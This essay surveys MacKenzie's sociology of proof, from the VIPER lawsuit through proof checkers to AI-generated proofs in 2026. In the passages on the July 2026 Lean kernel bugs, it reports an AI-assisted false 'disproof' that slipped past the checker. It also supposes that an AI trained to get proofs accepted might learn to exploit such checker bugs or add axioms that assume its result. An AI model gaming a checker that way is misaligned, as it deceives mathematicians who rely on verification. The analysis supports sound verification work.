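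Allan Pomerantz, a manager in the computer field, wrote to thank the journal for the first article he had enjoyed since joining its publisher in 1973. He said he now understood why he need not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. Another correspondent replied that a theorem either follows from a set of axioms or does not, and that a general election could not decide the matter. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of mathematical methods in programming, called the article a "political pamphlet from the middle ages", but he agreed that long formal proofs are unconvincing and wanted short proofs written by people. In a note on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport says that the article made excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions about verification, partly because it addressed only the most naive view of it.

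Reviewers of *Mechanizing Proof* still disagreed about the article decades later. Richard Clayton, writing in Times Higher Education (*Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, 2002), thought the article "still rings true". Groce calls MacKenzie's book a less polemical elaboration of the article's points, but one that does not simply endorse them. He thinks lighter methods, such as programs that automatically check certain properties of code, have since answered some of the original arguments.

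### The prediction and the VIPER lawsuit

In 1987 Eloína Peláez, James Fleck and MacKenzie predicted that a court might soon have to rule on what a mathematical proof is. They reasoned that standards of proof had varied in the past, and that companies and regulators would have strong reasons to dispute them. MacKenzie credits Bloor's programme for the idea.

A case arose within four years. Researchers at the Ministry of Defence's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses where a failure could kill people. They described it at four levels, from a specification of what each instruction should do, through two intermediate models, down to the logic gates. They then tried to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above. The ministry licensed parts of the technology to a small company, Charter Technologies, and the press reported that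 mathematicians could prove the chip free of design faults.

The links between the levels were of very different kinds. John Cullyer, who led the team, took three weeks to write an outline proof of the top link by hand. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University then used a theorem prover called HOL to turn it into a formal proof, which took six months and more than a million inferences. She then produced a partial proof of over seven million steps for the next level, but stopped in 1988 because finishing it would have taken much more work. For the bottom link, the team relied on simulation and on checking cases.

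Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, of the American company Computational Logic, assessed the work for NASA. They accepted only the top link as a formal proof, and said nobody had proved that the case-by-case check covered every case. In January 1991 Charter, which had sold few chips, sued the ministry, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested the suit. Charter went bankrupt before the High Court could hear it, so no judge ruled on the question.

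Nobody had found a fault in the chip's design, and the two sides largely agreed about what work the team had done. They disagreed about whether that work, as it stood just before the lawsuit, amounted to a proof. Martyn Thomas, who ran a British software company, defended the claim of proof after the case ended. He argued that if only formal proofs count, most of mathematics is unproved, and that the social processes that satisfy mathematicians should satisfy engineers too.

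MacKenzie calls this a near confirmation of the prediction. That is fair regarding the lawsuit, but the case is weaker evidence of a clash between two standards of proof. A check that may have missed some cases is also incomplete as a rigorous argument, and Cullyer had written "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of Brock and Hunt's draft report. A judge might not have had to define mathematical proof, since the court could have asked what a buyer would reasonably have understood from the ministry's claims. In April 1991, during the dispute, the ministry itself issued a standard that preferred formal proof to rigorous argument for the most critical software.

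MacKenzie also predicted that disputes would move on to the rules of logic used in formal proofs, and that these disputes too would end up in court. When he published the essay that Hersh reprinted, VIPER was still the only dispute over formal verification or automated proof to have led to litigation.

### Agreement, truth and derivability

Kempe's proof had a gap from the day it appeared, not just from when Heawood exposed it, and four colours were enough throughout. Differences in what people accept do not show that truth varies. The physicists Jean Bricmont and Alan Sokal made a broader version of this objection to the strong programme. According to Peter Ladkin, they held that treating truth as mere agreement between people is a form of radical scepticism at least as extreme as Descartes's doubt about everything.

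MacKenzie does not equate truth with agreement, so this charge, though serious, does not apply to him. In *Knowing Machines* he describes the equal treatment of true and false beliefs as a method for one limited task, explaining how people come to hold them. In the same book he counts deaths caused by computer failures without any relativism, and he says that sociologists need not deny that the real world influences belief. He also does not claim that people can turn any argument into a proof by agreeing on it. He thinks that trying to verify computer systems has proved worthwhile because it has found errors that conventional methods missed. *The Nature of Mathematical Proof* (Bundy, Atiyah and colleagues, 2005), an introduction that MacKenzie co-wrote, describes proof as one of humanity's highest intellectual achievements.

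A harder objection for MacKenzie is that formal derivability gives mathematicians an objective test. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, describes a "standard view" that a proof is rigorous if and only if someone can routinely translate it into a formal proof. This view is almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians, though many philosophers criticise it. If it is right, referees who accept a proof are judging whether such a translation exists, and they can be wrong even when they all agree.

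MacKenzie goes some way towards accepting this. He reports the common view that rigorous arguments are outlines of formal proofs, with gaps that one could usually fill. Designers of theorem provers also told him about bugs that would have let their programs prove statements they knew to be false. He notes that the designers treated these bugs as errors, not matters of dispute, and takes this as a sign of consensus about the basic process. This concession is important because once people have fixed the axioms and rules, whether a line follows from the earlier ones is no longer open to negotiation.

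Mathematicians still have to choose the axioms. Granville gives the example of the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory can neither refute nor prove it. Mathematicians could add an axiom to settle the question, but Granville says a radically new starting point will gain little support without very good reasons. Judgements of this kind fit MacKenzie's account well, but they don't affect most of mathematics, because the standard axioms have hardly changed in a century.

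Justifying rules of inference also leads to a regress. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, called his essay review of MacKenzie's book *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, after a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. The Tortoise accepts p and that p implies q, but will not accept q until Achilles writes down the rule for inferring it. Achilles adds the rule as another premise, the Tortoise asks for a rule for applying that one, and so on forever. At some point people have to follow a rule without further justification. But this is true of all reasoning, including a sociologist's, so it gives no special reason to think that mathematicians settle their results by negotiation.

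The mathematician Philip Davis went further than MacKenzie. In *Some Random Thoughts Generated by Reading the Article of Donald Mackenzie*, he wrote that mathematics has many cultures and many ways of validating a result, and that what people call proofs are only probabilities, though often very high ones. He had never read a proof that π is transcendental (not the solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients), but he accepted the result and used it in his work. He also cited the rules for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes, which required publication in a refereed journal, two years of general acceptance and then approval by a committee. Davis thought this came close to saying that mathematics is socially constructed. But the rules set out when the institute should pay. The committee has to decide whether the solution is correct, which would make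 no sense if its decision made the solution correct.

Other readers had fewer objections. Brian Hayes, reviewing the book for American Scientist (2002), said that MacKenzie was "not at all dogmatic" about whether proof is a formal exercise or a social process, and that he let both sides state their case. Dennis Hamilton (2003) wrote on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics that readers need not take a position on the strong programme to appreciate the book.

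Paulson, a computer scientist who develops software for formal proof, is wary of relying on acceptance alone. He discusses the same three features of a proof as Tymoczko, but he took them from a paper in which "convincing" meant only that mathematicians are convinced, even if they cannot survey the proof themselves. Paulson compared this to "justification by faith". Yet he does not think every proof must be surveyable. He accepts the result of an enormous computer search, which showed in 1989 that there is no projective plane of order 10, a geometry of 111 points and 111 lines in which every two points share exactly one line. He denies that such proofs make mathematics empirical. As he pointed out in 2023, extensive calculations supported the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the prime numbers, but nobody accepted them as a proof. The search for the plane covered every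 case, which the calculations on the Riemann hypothesis could not do.

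## What must be trusted when a machine produces or checks a proof

Paulson accepts the computer search for a projective plane because it covered every case. But nobody watched it do so, and people believe it did because they trust the program and its programmers. According to the publisher's summary of *Mechanizing Proof*, MacKenzie concludes that mechanizing proof does not "obviate the need for trust in our collective human judgment".

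His essay in Hersh's anthology raises four things that people still have to trust after a proof checker has accepted a formal proof:

- The specification says what its authors meant.
- The theorem prover or proof checker has no bug that lets false statements through.
- The hardware works, and so does the compiler, which translates the checker's source code into instructions for the machine.
- The logic is consistent, so its axioms and rules never lead to a contradiction.

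### How specialists ranked the risks

One specialist explained the problem of specification to MacKenzie with the example of a president who orders the military to shoot down all incoming Russian missiles. Someone has to turn that order into a formula, and no formal system can check that the formula matches what the president wanted. Specialists know that they are only comparing two mathematical models, but a lay person who hears that a system is "verified" may think it cannot fail. MacKenzie considered this misunderstanding dangerous. Fatal accidents involving computers result more often from how people and machines interact than from a failure of the computer itself, and users' undue trust plays a large part in them.

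The designers who told MacKenzie about bugs in their theorem provers said that there were few and that they had fixed each one they found. They knew of no bug that had produced a false result without someone quickly noticing, but they could not promise that no bugs were left. One insider called the soundness of the logic "a really tiny bit" of the risk, and errors in the tool a slightly larger but still small part. Almost all of them worried more about specifications that failed to express what people intended.

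These people were judging their own products, and nobody can report a false result that has escaped notice. Their ranking is still plausible, because many users run the same checker on many proofs and so have many chances to find its bugs, whereas a specification may be new each time.

They disagreed about decision procedures, programs that answer "true" or "false" for a certain type of statement without producing a proof. Some thought them harmless. Another compared using an unverified procedure to "selling your soul to the Devil", because the user gains enormous power but loses the proof. Appel and Haken's reducibility programs were decision procedures.

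### The regress and the small kernel

Checking a proof with a program seems to require another proof that the program is correct, then a program to check that proof, and so on. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that verifiers who doubt one "hairy great thing" produce another to show that it is correct, and that the resulting regress "serves them jolly well right". The mathematician Thomas Hales quoted part of this interview in his 2008 article *Formal Proof* and attributed it to Alan Robinson, a pioneer of automated proof.

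Hales replied that it is "a rather manageable regress". His example was HOL Light, a proof checker with three axioms and ten rules of inference. The kernel, which applies them, has fewer than 500 lines of code. HOL Light's programming language treats theorems as a special type of data that only the kernel can create. Users can add any search program they like, but a faulty one cannot create a false theorem unless the kernel has a bug. Hales estimated that ordinary software goes on sale with about one bug per hundred lines. But logicians can read 500 lines closely, and the same lines check everything from number theory to chip designs.

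Users had found about three to five bugs in each of the leading systems over 15 to 20 years. Hales knew of only one retraction caused by a bug in a prover. In 1995 a memory error led to a claim that a program called REVEAL had solved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra. A different program proved the conjecture a year later.

MacKenzie wrote that nobody had yet formally verified a whole theorem prover. John Harrison, the designer of HOL Light, later came close. Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so Harrison produced two proofs. In one, the full system proves the soundness of a version without the axiom of infinity. In the other, a version with an extra, stronger axiom proves the soundness of the full system. Anyone who doubts the full system's logic has even more reason to doubt the stronger one. The proofs are more useful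 against programming errors, because they cover the kernel's code as well as its logic. But they rely on a model of the programming language, which may not match how the language behaves on a real machine. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) cites a similar project by Carneiro for Lean, the proof checker behind most of the recent AI results. Xavier Leroy's verified C compiler reduces how much people must trust compilers.

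Hales also proposed translating proofs from one system to another. If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will accept only one bad proof in a million.

Two bugs in Lean's kernel tested these defences in July 2026. Either could have let someone prove any statement, including false ones. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin used an OpenAI model to help find the bug that the developers fixed on 22 July. Exploiting it required a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. Comparator, the tool that the developers recommend for checking suspicious proofs, was not affected.

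The bug they fixed on 28 July was worse, because it could get past comparator too. Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the "disproof". In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after the report.

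An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one. According to Lean's notes on the repair, Kumar showed how to write a proof that exploited both. Hales's multiplication does not apply to such a proof, because someone has chosen it to make both checkers fail. This matters more when AI systems write the proofs, since a system trained to get proofs accepted might learn to look for such bugs. Once a bug is known, though, anyone can limit the damage by running old proofs through the repaired kernel, where those that depended on the bug will fail.

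### The four-colour theorem in a proof checker

In 1986 John McCarthy called for more use of the computer, not less. His *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* suggested starting with a simple, slow program for testing reducibility and proving it correct. Programmers could then speed it up through changes that provably kept its results the same. A proof checker would check the proof of correctness, and people could prove the checker correct too. Nobody would have to prove anything about the methods used to find the list of configurations, because the tests would reject a bad list.

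Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, began in 2000 by trying to prove the correctness of part of the program that Robertson's team had written. Running a program repeatedly on the same input is weak evidence that it is correct, Gonthier pointed out, because it cannot reveal a mistake by the programmer. His proof succeeded, but he then had to ask whether his specification was right. He had proved that whenever the program returned "yes", the configuration had a certain property. Someone still had to check by reading that this was the property the rest of the argument needed. He saw no way to avoid this except to formalise the entire proof, which he finished doing in 2005 using the proof checker Coq (now Rocq).

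The reducibility part works as follows:

1. Gonthier defined in Coq's language what it means for a configuration to be reducible.
2. He wrote a program that tests a configuration and returns "true" or "false".
3. He proved in Coq that if the program returns "true", the configuration is reducible.
4. Coq ran the program on each of the 633 configurations.

The program is a decision procedure that Gonthier verified, so users can rely on its computation and still have a proof. For the largest rings, a single run covers about 20 million cases, but the proof that uses it takes only two lines. If Gonthier had specified the wrong property for the program, the later steps that rely on that property would have failed.

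People still have to check the statement of the theorem. In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier counts about 200 lines of definitions that a reader must understand, including those for the real numbers. Coq checks the other 60,000 or so lines. Gonthier treats a map as a set of regions in the plane that do not overlap. Two regions are adjacent if their borders share a point that is not a corner, and a corner is a point on the border of three or more regions. Stating even this simple theorem takes care, because borders that wiggle infinitely often can produce a whole line segment of corners.

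| What people must trust | Appel and Haken, 1976 | Gonthier, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The theorem's wording, and informal accounts of what the programs should do | About 200 lines of definitions |
| Prover or checker | Programs written for this proof, and people's hand checks | Coq |
| Compiler and hardware | The machines that ran the tests | Ordinary computers and the compiler for Coq |
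| Logic | Ordinary mathematics | Coq's logic and the law of the excluded middle |

Gonthier's proof still requires some of each of the four kinds of trust. He replaced special-purpose code and months of tiring hand checks with general-purpose software that other people test every day. He also removed the need to trust the specifications of the proof's own programs, but readers must still trust the specification of the theorem, the compiler, the hardware and the consistency of the logic. He thought the axioms for real numbers in Coq's standard library might conflict with Coq's logic, so he constructed the real numbers himself.

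Science (2005) asked graph theorists about the result and found that they either hadn't heard of it or were sceptical. Bojan Mohar had no serious doubts about the computers, but said he could not confirm that Gonthier had translated the human proof correctly. But if the 200 lines state the theorem and Coq is sound, the theorem is proved even if Gonthier's proof differs from the human one. Others asked why they should trust Coq. Gonthier answered that its code was open, it had about a hundred active users and it had been tested by experience. He added that readers of an ordinary proof also rely on the physical fact that the ink does not change when they turn back a page.

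### The Kepler proof and the mathematicians

Around 2000, MacKenzie wondered whether a new computer-assisted proof would be as controversial as the 1976 one. Hales had announced in 1998 that he had proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges. His proof consisted of about 300 pages of text and 40,000 lines of code. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and reported that they were "99 percent" certain. The editor told Hales that they had run out of energy and would never be able to certify it. As far as Hales knew, none of them had examined the code carefully.

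Hales then set out to produce a formal proof. Hersh, in his introduction to the anthology that reprinted MacKenzie's essay, wrote that he knew nobody who thought the project could be completed, or that everyone would accept the result if it was. Hales and his collaborators completed it in 2014. Mathematicians had debated whether the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem was the right sort of proof. The Kepler referees had a more practical problem because human checking had failed to produce a verdict, which the formal proof then provided.

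MacKenzie also thought that mainstream mathematicians were still firmly committed to rigorous argument, which was true at the time. In 2005 Freek Wiedijk, a specialist in proof checking, told Science that mathematicians didn't know about the technology, weren't interested in it and didn't believe it. Since then, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze has asked for help with one of his own proofs because he had "some small lingering doubts" about it. Lean's slides from June 2026 describe how a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, making only minor corrections. The slides list six Fields medallists who have taken part in work with Lean. Mathematicians have not given up rigorous argument, though, and even AI companies usually publish a written proof alongside the Lean code.

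### Three AI results of 2026

MacKenzie's April 2026 CV lists no later book or article on automated proof, so applying his analysis to the following cases is an inference from his work. He may not agree with it.

In October 2026 OpenAI submitted an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists, meaning that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Lean had checked the proof. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, spent the following weeks examining its definitions and statements, and accepted the proof in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. For them, the hard question was whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced.

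The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A statement that a theory with certain properties exists may be true because a different theory has those properties. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a fault that proof checkers do not test for.

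The committee exercised the collective judgement MacKenzie describes, but it had to decide what counts as Yang–Mills theory rather than what counts as a proof, the question mathematicians faced in 1976. MacKenzie expected disputes to move to the rules of logic, but this one was about the statement, the credit and when to release the material.

The second case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and found a case in which a smoothly moving fluid, pushed by a smooth external force, develops a point where the equations break down. OpenAI again supplied both a written proof and a Lean version. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published claim was narrower than the announcement had suggested,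 and that OpenAI said it would not claim the million-dollar prize. Readers of the announcement could have trusted Lean completely and still misunderstood what OpenAI had proved. In his 1996 article, MacKenzie warned that commercial and regulatory pressures tempt people to claim certainty for verified systems and that they should resist, a warning that applies equally to press releases about theorems.

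The third case is a set of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw only that Lean code was attached could easily have assumed that it did.

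The same post shows how a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, because no proof of the statement would pass the checker. Mistakes that make a statement too strong tend to be caught this way. A statement that is too weak, like OpenAI's first version of the Yang–Mills theorem, can have a valid proof, so people have to find the mistake by reading the statement.

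The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, and checking the statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional groups that fit no general family. Xena thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had proved it. The proof is good evidence against a definition that accidentally leaves out a group, because the omission would make the theorem false, but it would not expose a definition that lets in too much.

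In another case, language models formalised a theorem in quantum complexity theory, and experts (the team and one of the mathematicians behind the original proof) then audited the statement and every definition beneath it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) also describes automatic checks that the proof contained no unfinished steps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. Such checks are necessary because a program that can add axioms could assume what it has to prove.

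Rerunning a proof is not always easy either. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, a task for which Kevin Buzzard had a grant lasting several years. When Buzzard tried to check the 13 million lines of code, his computer ran out of memory. The code compiled after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Appel had said that any doubtful reader could repeat the 1976 computation, but for a proof of this size, most readers will have to rely on the few people who have such a machine.

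Not every AI proof raises these problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to an 80-year-old geometry problem about distances between points. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes experts who called the method "clever" and "elegant". They could judge it as they would a colleague's rigorous argument.

### Understanding after the proof

The complaint that the 1976 proof did not explain anything has returned on a much larger scale. In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They said that solving such problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

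A proof checker can't resolve this complaint, but working with one sometimes helps. Gonthier had to make every step explicit and found new mathematics as a result, including a simpler way to define when a map can be drawn in the plane. But he did the work himself. If an AI system writes millions of lines that nobody reads, people gain such insight only if someone goes back to look for it. Guu (2026) argues in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* that producing proofs is not enough to give a community formal mathematics it can trust and reuse.

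The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have tried to make authors show they understand their work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules allow each author at most five submissions, which appear in public under the authors' names. Each submission must come with a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Previous editions drew about 800 submissions, but the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026.

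De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that nobody would discuss long machine proofs, so mathematicians would have no reason to believe them. Proof checkers have largely removed the need to discuss a proof in order to believe it. The STOC rules give authors another reason to discuss their proofs, to show that at least one person understands them. A video is a weak test of understanding, since an author can learn to present an argument without being able to extend it or find its limits. Questions from an expert would be harder to prepare for, but with 1,665 submissions there may not be enough experts to ask them.
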